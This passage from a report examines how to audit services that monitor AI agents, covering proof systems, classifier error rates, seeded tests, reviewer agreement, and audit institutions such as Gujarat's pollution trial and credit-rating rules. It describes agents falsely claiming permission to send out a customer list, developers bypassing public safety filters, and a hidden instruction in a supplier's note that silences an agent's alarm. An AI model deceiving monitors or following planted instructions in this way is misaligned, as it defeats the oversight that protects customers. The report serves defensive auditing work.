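Even if the invented service adopted every safeguard described so far and gave customers a valid proof with every verdict, its classifier would still accept any agent's own statement as permission. If one of A's agents falsely claimed permission to send a customer list to an outside address, A would get the wrong verdict, "not flagged", with a valid proof attached.

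"Sound" has two meanings here. A proof system is cryptographically sound if nobody can use it to prove a false statement about a computation, except with negligible probability. A verdict is sound, as before, if it is right under the rule and the facts. The proof of A's verdict is cryptographically sound, but it doesn't cover the published rule or what A's staff had authorised.

The service could include the published rule in the proof if someone could write the rule as a computation, as they could with "flag any upload to an address that is not on this list". But whether an upload is "without authorisation" depends on contracts, job roles and conversations, which is why the service uses a language model. A commitment fixes the model's weights and the wording of its instruction, whether or not they implement the rule well.

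*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a protocol for settling payments between AI agents that similarly separates execution (what an agent did) from performance (whether that met its obligation). For example, an agent can make a valid payment for a flight to the wrong airport. The paper also uses "soundness" in a third sense, to mean that no financially important settlement may rest on evidence below an agreed grade. A customer who reads that a monitoring product is "sound" should ask which sense the company means.

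### Wrong verdicts with valid proofs

A safety filter's verdict can carry a valid attestation and still be wrong. Jin and colleagues, who attested the safety filters of AI agents, also measured how accurate those filters were. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 59% and a recall of 54% on unsafe content. At those rates, for every 100 unsafe items, it would correctly flag 54, miss 46, and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones.

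Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11% of the safe items. At the same error rates on A's traffic, where only 10 of 10,000 actions were breaches, it would catch about five breaches and raise about 1,100 false alarms.

Llama Guard 3 is an old model, from 2024. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three newer filters on 13 public datasets of harmful content, attacks on AI systems and harmless text.

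| Filter | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Unsafe items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6% | 49% |

The datasets behind these figures differ from ToxicChat and include attacks designed to deceive AI systems, and the filters are small open models, so the figures don't show that filters have stopped improving. Watcher does much better in Apollo Research's own test, catching 92.9% of serious actions. Even so, it would miss about seven in every 100, and a proof that the classifier ran would be just as valid for those seven.

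Jin and colleagues also point out that their filter has to be public, so a dishonest developer can search for ways around it and then present valid attestations with harmful responses. Their example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice and whose developer has bypassed the filter. They warn against advertising an attestation as proof of safety, and suggest that users ask for attestations of filters that researchers already regard as best practice. Keeping an instruction secret would hinder such attacks, but customers then couldn't judge it for themselves.

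### A correct record of half a session

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) distinguishes the integrity of a record from its coverage. Integrity means nobody has altered the record undetected, while coverage is what the record is about. The paper illustrates the difference with figures that Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, published about its own system.

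Certisyn's system read 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times and hashed what it received. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the system might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the system would accept. The other eight were compressed files cut off at the same limit. The hash of a partial reading is correct, and the company could sign, log and attest it, but it is evidence only about the part the system read.

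The same thing could happen to C. Suppose the classifier reads only the first 100,000 tokens of a session, and C's agent uploads a customer list after that point. The classifier correctly finds no breach in what it read, and C receives a valid proof of "not flagged". If the service hashed the full transcript before shortening it, the hash would even match the hash of C's own copy.

Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend attaching a statement of scope to every important record: whether the reading was complete, which population the record came from, and what the system excluded and why. A monitoring service could add to each receipt the number of actions in the session and the number that the classifier read. C could then compare the first number with its own count and ask about any gap.

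Certisyn's figures also show why C should compare content as well as length. The hashes of 298 pages changed between readings, but 294 of those pages kept the same number of bytes, so a check of length alone would have missed their changes.

Even a complete record can describe a filter that isn't fully working. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a filter package that shipped with a fault: most of its rules didn't load, and no warning appeared. Attesting the package would not by itself have exposed the problem, so they recommend recording which rules the program has loaded when it runs.

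### One classifier, unequal errors

A service can run the same classifier with the same threshold for everyone and still make far more mistakes for some customers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in five commercial services that detect hate speech. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four sets of labelled texts.

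Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful texts in a set of long, explicit comments, but 52% in a set where the hatred was mostly implied. Perspective API missed 21% in the first set and 75% in the second. Suppose two forums subscribe to Amazon's service with identical settings, and one attracts open abuse while the other attracts coded remarks. At these rates, the service would miss more than six times as many posts per 100 hateful posts on the second forum as on the first, and each miss could come with a valid proof that the agreed model had run.

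An average error rate can hide a much higher error rate for texts about one group. Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless texts in the set of implied hatred. Hartmann and colleagues also looked at 400 texts from that set about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. The service flagged 385 of them, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

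Some of the errors probably came from the thresholds. On the implied set, Perspective API gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one in 83% of random pairs, but only 62% of its verdicts were right. It flagged almost no harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught more hateful ones but also raised some false alarms. On the explicit comments, 88% of its verdicts were right at the existing threshold. A service that uses one threshold for everyone can therefore satisfy the equality claim and still serve some customers badly.

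These services have changed since 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. Differences between groups can also arise because the texts about one group include more borderline cases. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences, identical except for the group they named. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

An auditor of a monitoring service could use the same technique by changing only the line of business in a session. If the service flags an agent for emailing a schedule to a freight carrier but not to a law firm, the classifier may be reacting to the type of company. Sending the same session through two accounts wouldn't reveal this, because both would get the same verdict.

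### Proofs about an agreed set of answers

Examining the committed classifier may not reveal whether its verdicts are sound, because theory shows that some hidden flaws can escape inspection. But the service can prove how the classifier performs on cases that someone has already labeled with the right answers.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, do this for calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. They were concerned about companies whose models decline to decide when they are unsure. A lender could abuse this option by making its model appear unsure about applicants it wanted to avoid. Their method has four steps:

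1. The company commits to its model, and the auditor supplies a reference set of cases with the right answers.
2. The company proves that it has run the committed model on every case, without revealing the model's weights.
3. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates, for each bin, the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. It proves that it has done this correctly.
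4. It reveals only whether every gap is below a published limit.

Suppose one bin contains 50 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 46 of them are right. The model is right 92% of the time in that bin, so the gap is 32 percentage points, and the company fails if the limit is 10.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the idea on models whose confidence they had deliberately lowered for one kind of case. In an image-recognition task, accuracy fell only from 83.98% to 83.92%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the change. But in the affected bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 58 percentage points. With loan data, it was 11 points.

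Proving the result took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model. For a larger model that predicted people's ages from photographs, it was estimated to take 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs. FlashProve's speed on a much larger model suggests that proving times could fall.

The method depends heavily on the reference set. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected cases from it, the manipulation became much harder to detect. Letting the company supply the set is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust that it is representative. A failed test doesn't prove cheating, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

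A monitoring service could adapt this method to prove that its committed classifier gives the right verdict on at least 95% of 1,000 reference sessions. If 100 of those sessions contained an agent's false claim of permission, the invented service would fail. If none did, it could pass with a valid proof and go on misjudging such claims. The auditor should hand over the sessions only after the service has committed to its classifier, because otherwise the staff could write an instruction to fit them. Even then, the proof would show only that the classifier agrees with whoever wrote the reference answers.

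### When the right answer needs an expert

A reference set works because someone has judged the cases beforehand. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study checks that need an expert's judgment or a measurement on the confidential data itself. In one example, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer shouldn't see the records but wants to know whether a physician would support that conclusion.

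Here the physician is an oracle, an outside source that a computation can query but can't inspect. The AI system must prove that it holds records *w* for which the check, with the oracle's help, accepts the conclusion *x*. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can do this in zero knowledge for every such check, even if the employer's side is allowed to spend much longer than the check itself takes.

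The argument uses an oracle that gives random answers, which can be pictured as a huge table of random zeros and ones with one row for every possible secret. A secret is valid only if its row is all zeros. A dishonest prover can pick any row and send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. The verifier can catch the lie only by querying the oracle about that row. A verifier who reliably catches liars must therefore find out which row the prover is using, and that row identifies the secret.

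The impossibility also applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It rules out a general method, but some particular checks can still be private.

The result changes if the oracle signs its answers. The prover can then show that it has genuine signed answers supporting its conclusion, without revealing the questions or the data. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every such check and that verification is fast, assuming only that secure hash functions exist. But the oracle sees the questions, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine answers and protect its key.

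For a monitoring service, the signer could be an outside reviewer who reads a sample of C's sessions and signs a judgment on each. The service could then prove to an auditor that its verdicts matched at least 95% of those judgments, without revealing the sessions. If the reviewer also accepted an agent's unverified claim that it had permission, the proof would be valid, but the matching verdicts would still be wrong.

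### Seeded cases

The auditor can test for the misreading directly by writing 60 sessions in which an agent claims permission that nobody gave, and placing them among ordinary traffic. If the classifier accepts one in 20 of these false claims, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

The auditor also needs sessions in which someone gave permission, because a classifier that flags everything would catch all 60 breaches. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to report their own detection and false-flag rates together. They cite a test in which Certisyn ran its instrument on 60 cases with four kinds of fault and on 60 clean cases. The instrument flagged none of the clean cases, which is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to about 5%. The test didn't involve AI agents, but its design would suit a monitoring service.

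Seeded cases share the limits of other aimed tests, and invented breaches are often clearer than real ones.

Someone also has to decide the right answer for each test case. Suppose a manager told an agent to "share the figures with the client", and the agent sent the whole customer list. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the manager authorised that. The auditor should have several people from outside the service label each case independently before the test. The auditor can then report the cases on which they disagree separately, rather than drop them. For their overall results on two of the four datasets, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts that every labeller had judged the same way. This gives a clearer answer key but probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because the difficult cases are missing.

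### Blind re-judging by people

Reviewers can also judge real sessions again. The auditor draws a sample of past sessions and gives two reviewers the rule, the transcript and the customer's disclosed settings, but not the service's verdict. If they knew the verdict, they might simply go along with it. Here is an invented result for 200 sessions:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer doesn't flag |
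|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 12 | 8 |
| First reviewer doesn't flag | 8 | 172 |

The reviewers agree on 184 sessions, or 92%. But each flags 10% of the sessions, so they would agree on 82% even if they chose those sessions at random (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both reviewers flag only 12 of the 28 sessions that at least one of them flags.

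The auditor can calculate the same figure for the classifier and each reviewer. If it is also about 0.56, the classifier agrees with the reviewers as well as they agree with each other. In that case the rule may be too vague, and replacing the classifier won't help much.

Re-judging is much better at finding false alarms than missed breaches. In the earlier example, the service flagged 24 of A's 10,000 actions and missed one breach. Reviewers can read all 24 flagged cases and find the 15 false alarms. But if they read a random 300 of the 9,976 unflagged actions, they have only a 3% chance of finding the missed breach.

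Reviewers can have high agreement and still be wrong. If the transcript contains only the agent's claim of permission, both reviewers may believe it, as the classifier did. They need a way to ask the customer what its staff authorised. Reviewers can also share prejudices, and Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which human moderators' stereotypes affected the labels used to train classifiers.

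Replacing the reviewers with language models would be cheaper but wouldn't remove this problem. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list known weaknesses of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for answers they wrote themselves. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

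### Appeals

Appeals can bring in facts from outside the transcript, but only if somebody has a reason to challenge the verdict. A customer that could lose access to a model will contest a false alarm but has little reason to report a breach that its provider missed.

Statistics on appeals are hard to interpret. Suppose a service issues 1,000 flags, customers appeal 50, and the service withdraws 40. At most 80% of the appeals succeeded because the service had been wrong, but that is little evidence of how many of the other 950 flags were wrong. Customers may have accepted many of them because the flags were right, or because appealing was too much trouble. An auditor could ask reviewers to judge a random sample of those 950.

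It also matters who decides the appeal. If the service sends the appeal back to the same model with the same instruction, the model may repeat its mistake. If a developer at the customer's company can clear the flag, as with some of Watcher's blocks, the developer may care more about finishing the task than about the rule. The auditor should have independent reviewers check a sample of the appeal decisions too.

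### A second model that looks for mistakes

Some contracts forbid people from reading the customer's traffic. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft designed CorrectGuard for this situation. A second model receives the text and the filter's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. It learns from public datasets with known answers, so nobody has to read the customer's traffic.

To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they prepared the second model on 12 of their 13 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. The most accurate versions used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was right 69% of the time on average, so assuming that all its verdicts were right would be correct 69% of the time. The best version of CorrectGuard correctly judged 83% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts. It found 62% of the wrong ones, and 74% of the verdicts it called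 wrong were wrong.

Other versions give each verdict a score, which helps in deciding what to check first. With the best of these, a service could accept between 24% and 36% of a filter's verdicts at an observed error rate of 10%, and send the rest to a stronger model. The scores are less useful as probabilities, because on unfamiliar datasets even the best version's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for ranking verdicts, not for estimating a filter's overall accuracy.

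Another version is for customers who don't want even a machine to read their text. It receives only a string of ones and zeros derived from the text, with random noise added. It was between 0.5 percentage points worse and 3.1 points better than assuming every verdict was right. At a 10% error rate, it could accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two filters'.

CorrectGuard treats the human labels in the public datasets as the right answers. Those labels cover harmful content and attacks on AI systems, not whether an agent had a particular customer's permission to send a file. The second model may also make the same mistakes as the classifier. If both accept an agent's false claim of permission, the second model will rate the wrong verdict as probably right.

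If the customer allows it, an auditor could use the ranking to choose which sessions people read. Suppose the breach that the service missed is among the tenth of A's unflagged actions whose verdicts CorrectGuard ranks as least trustworthy. Reading 300 actions from that tenth would give reviewers a 30% chance of finding the breach, compared with 3% for 300 drawn from all the unflagged actions. But if CorrectGuard ranked the wrong verdict above that tenth, reviewers would have no chance of finding the breach there, so the auditor should also have them read some actions chosen at random.

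## Institutions that check auditors and what they have achieved

An auditor who discovers B's secret threshold still has to report it. If the service chose the auditor and pays the fee, the auditor could lose next year's work by submitting an unwelcome report. The best field evidence on managing this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in India, and the closest legal precedent comes from credit ratings.

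### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules included strong safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

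Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year trial (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Before the trial, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the existing audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

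The trial covered 473 factories, and a lottery put about half of them under new rules:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result.
- **Central payment:** the auditor received 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever the report said.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
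- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old rules. The table compares the two groups. Particulates are fine solids in smoke, such as soot.

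| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole improvement, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new ones.

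Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those factories, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

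Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some clues. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, and audit firms that had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

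### What a monitoring service could adopt

A monitoring service being audited is in the same position as the factory. Its customers could pay a small levy into a fund, which would choose an auditor at random from a list and pay them a fixed fee. The fee has to cover all the work the audit takes, including the hours people spend deciding the right verdict for each test session. Otherwise the auditor has the same reason to do careless work as the auditors in Gujarat.

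Back-checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a second auditor can resend exactly the same sessions or re-examine the same saved verdicts, whereas pollution changes between visits. If an auditor files five false reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets checked. The service would have to exempt both auditors from any contract terms that restrict testing.

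Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to transfer to this setting. It would work for results that someone else can reproduce, such as the number of sessions on which A and B got different verdicts, or the auditor's score on seeded cases. But it would work badly when the auditor has to judge whether a manager's vague instruction authorised an upload, because rewarding an auditor for agreeing with a second auditor would encourage both to guess what the other will say.

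The service would also need a reason to care about the result. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory, but a monitoring service may face nothing worse than losing customers. The fund should therefore publish the reports, or at least send them to every customer.

### Rules for credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, using a published methodology. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

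After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress added Section 15E(r) to the Securities Exchange Act, requiring the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules on how credit rating agencies apply and change their methodologies. The SEC did so in Rule 17g-8, which requires agencies to have policies reasonably designed to achieve the results in the left column below. The right column gives an equivalent for the invented service.

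| Rating agency | Monitoring service |
|---|---|
| The board approves methodologies, including the models they use | Senior managers approve the classifier's instruction as well as the published rule |
| The agency applies a material change consistently to every current and future rating it covers | A, B and C all move to the new instruction |
| It promptly publishes material changes, the reasons for them, and how likely they are to alter current ratings | The service announces the March rewrite and its expected effect on alerts |
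| It promptly publishes notice of significant errors that may alter current ratings | The service tells customers that its classifier has been accepting agents' own claims of permission |
| It discloses which version of a methodology it used for a rating | Each verdict carries the version of the instruction |

These duties cover the consistency, notice and equality claims almost exactly, but Congress deliberately left out sound judgment. The law forbids the Commission to regulate the substance of ratings or methodologies, as its staff explain in SEC (2025). Registration is not an endorsement, so users have to judge the quality of the ratings themselves.

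Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is stricter about errors. Its *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) says an agency must promptly tell the regulator about any error in a methodology or its application, even if no rating changes. Under a similar duty, the invented service would have to report B's threshold even in the week when every score was clear-cut and every verdict was right. The FCA also counts models, key assumptions and criteria as part of the methodology, so a company couldn't rewrite one of these and claim the methodology was unchanged.

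### What examiners found

SEC staff examine every registered agency at least once a year. In the examinations that ended in September 2024, they found apparent breaches at eight of the ten agencies. Several would be familiar to an auditor of a monitoring service:

- A medium-sized agency rated one organisation for about five years without applying all the methodologies that it should have. Several rating committees missed the error before the chair of one noticed it in 2023. The agency then reported itself.
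- Another agency's board approved a methodology but not a quantitative tool that appeared to have a significant effect on the ratings. A monitoring service would make the same mistake if its managers approved the published rule and never looked at the classifier's instruction.
- A large agency had no policy that required it to publish prompt notice of every kind of significant error in its methodologies.
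- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales spoke to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings. The agency then held an unscheduled committee meeting, apparently in response.

These are the staff's conclusions, and no court or tribunal has ruled on them. The staff chose which files to read partly based on risk, so the findings don't give an error rate. The findings mostly cover 2023, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a newer staff report from April 2026.

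Similar faults appeared a decade earlier. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methodologies, and that all the large agencies had kept inadequate records. Yearly examinations evidently find inconsistent practice, but it is much harder to tell whether they reduce it. The SEC examines every registered agency, so, unlike in Gujarat, there is no unexamined group for comparison.

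The SEC can also refuse to recognise an agency's ratings. In August 2026, it denied recognition to Egan-Jones, a small agency, for its ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities. It ruled that the agency's application contained inaccurate information, according to Corso (2026) in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*.

Another SEC rule limits an agency's dependence on any one client. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption in March 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) objected that small agencies have fewer clients, and that most of its business comes from investors, who have less reason to want a flattering rating.

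The same limit would be difficult for auditors of monitoring services to meet. An auditor would need at least 11 clients to keep each one below 10% of its revenue, and a specialist might struggle to find that many services to audit. Paying auditors from a common fund would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### Three grades of independence

An auditor's independence depends only partly on who pays. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

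| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, prompts and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The provider's logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
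| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware or verifiable computation |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved clean report can attack whichever scale is weakest. An auditor with a regulator's mandate gets grade 3 for control, but the audit as a whole still gets 0 if that auditor relies on the service's own model and its own account of events.

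Gujarat's ordinary auditors would get grade 2 for control, and the randomly assigned ones grade 3. The trial is some evidence that moving from grade 2 to grade 3 matters, although the new rules also introduced back-checks and higher pay. It provides no evidence about the other two scales.

If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. This affects audits that use AI to re-judge Watcher's verdicts. An auditor who used Claude Opus 4.7 would be using the same model that makes Watcher's final decision by default. A person who re-judges the sessions shares none of these components.

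Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the weakest-link rule treats grade 2 for control and grade 2 for evidence as equally strong, although nobody has measured whether they are. Splitting one grade into two would change some audits' overall grades even though nothing about the audits had changed.

### Auditors who make the same mistakes

Hiring more auditors helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each of *n* auditors misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two auditors' misses is *r*. For independent auditors, the variance of the share who miss it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The group is then only as informative as a smaller number of independent auditors, which is

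*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Auditors | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors amounts to more than two independent ones.

Correlation between auditors' misses also makes it more likely that a fault gets past all of them. If two auditors each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% do when the correlation is 0.5.

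The nine AI judges mentioned earlier were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so auditors' misses may be more or less correlated than that. Using different software doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

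Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how well different audits would catch faults in an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. The faults include a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from raising an alarm, and an operator rewriting the log afterwards. The figures below are modelled, not observed, and each gives the chance that the audit both finds and reports a fault that the agent missed.

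| Audit | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed log | 8.9% | 90% |
| Outside firm, no shared learned components, attested records | 77.3% | 90% |

The percentages depend on assumptions that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, such as that an auditor using the same model family as the agent shares the causes of 90% of its misses with the agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. An outside firm with a tamper-evident log can catch a rewritten record but still miss the hidden instruction, because the instruction misleads the firm's model too.

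### AI law and standards in late 2026

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including impartiality, for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which a company governs its AI. If a monitoring service applied for such a certificate, the standard would apply to whoever assessed it. But the certificate would cover only how the service manages its AI, so B could still have a secret threshold.

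California has gone further towards regulating auditors themselves. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which employ people to evaluate AI systems, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also appointed a group of experts to report in November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the group will recommend whether to require developers of the most powerful systems to have evaluators embedded in their companies, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

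These measures are aimed at evaluators who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. Jefferson Public Radio mentions no duty for monitoring services. A service could choose to hire a registered evaluator, but whether its classifier counts as a system to evaluate would depend on the laws' definitions. If the expert group recommends a standard for adequate audits, the standard could be more useful to the service's customers than the registry, because it might specify how many tests an auditor must run and what the report must contain.

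The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

The conflict of interest seen in Gujarat has already appeared in AI evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit they watch what they say because they hope companies will give them access again. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The signers also want several groups to get the same access as a company's own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

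Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong requirements prevent companies from testing just for show.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license private verifiers of AI systems. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar. The government would set standards for outcomes, and developers that opted in and earned a verifier's certificate would get partial protection from liability. A verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence.

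Freedman argues that this would insulate technical facts from political decisions about coercion. Competition is also supposed to push verifiers to find better ways of measuring safety. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers in Fathom's version have no such power.

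Scholl, a policy analyst, expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost instead. Before the 2008 crash, government-certified rating agencies gave their top rating to risky packages of loans. The banks that sold the packages paid for the ratings, and an agency that refused to give a top rating could lose the business to one that would. Penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. As a more recent example, Scholl cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

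Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. But Scholl argues that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve safety measurement.

The Gujarat trial supports Scholl on the first point. The threat of losing a licence is weak if nobody repeats the auditors' measurements. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their licences for false reports, and under the old rules they still overstated compliance by 29 percentage points.

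On the second point, the trial gives Freedman's side a partial answer. Auditors under the new rules couldn't compete for factories' business, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate, and their reports appear to have improved. However, the bonus rewarded careful use of a standard method, and nobody was trying to invent a better one. Methods for auditing AI are less mature than those for measuring pollution, so assigning auditors by random draw, with no other reward for better methods, could hold back their development. A government or a customers' fund could separately pay for research into new tests.

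How far the dispute applies to monitoring services depends on why customers buy them. A company that wants to stop its own agents from leaking files has good reason to prefer a strict service and an auditor who finds the service's mistakes. A company that needs a clean record to show an insurer or regulator has the same incentive as a factory in Gujarat, so it may prefer a lenient service, which may then prefer a lenient auditor.
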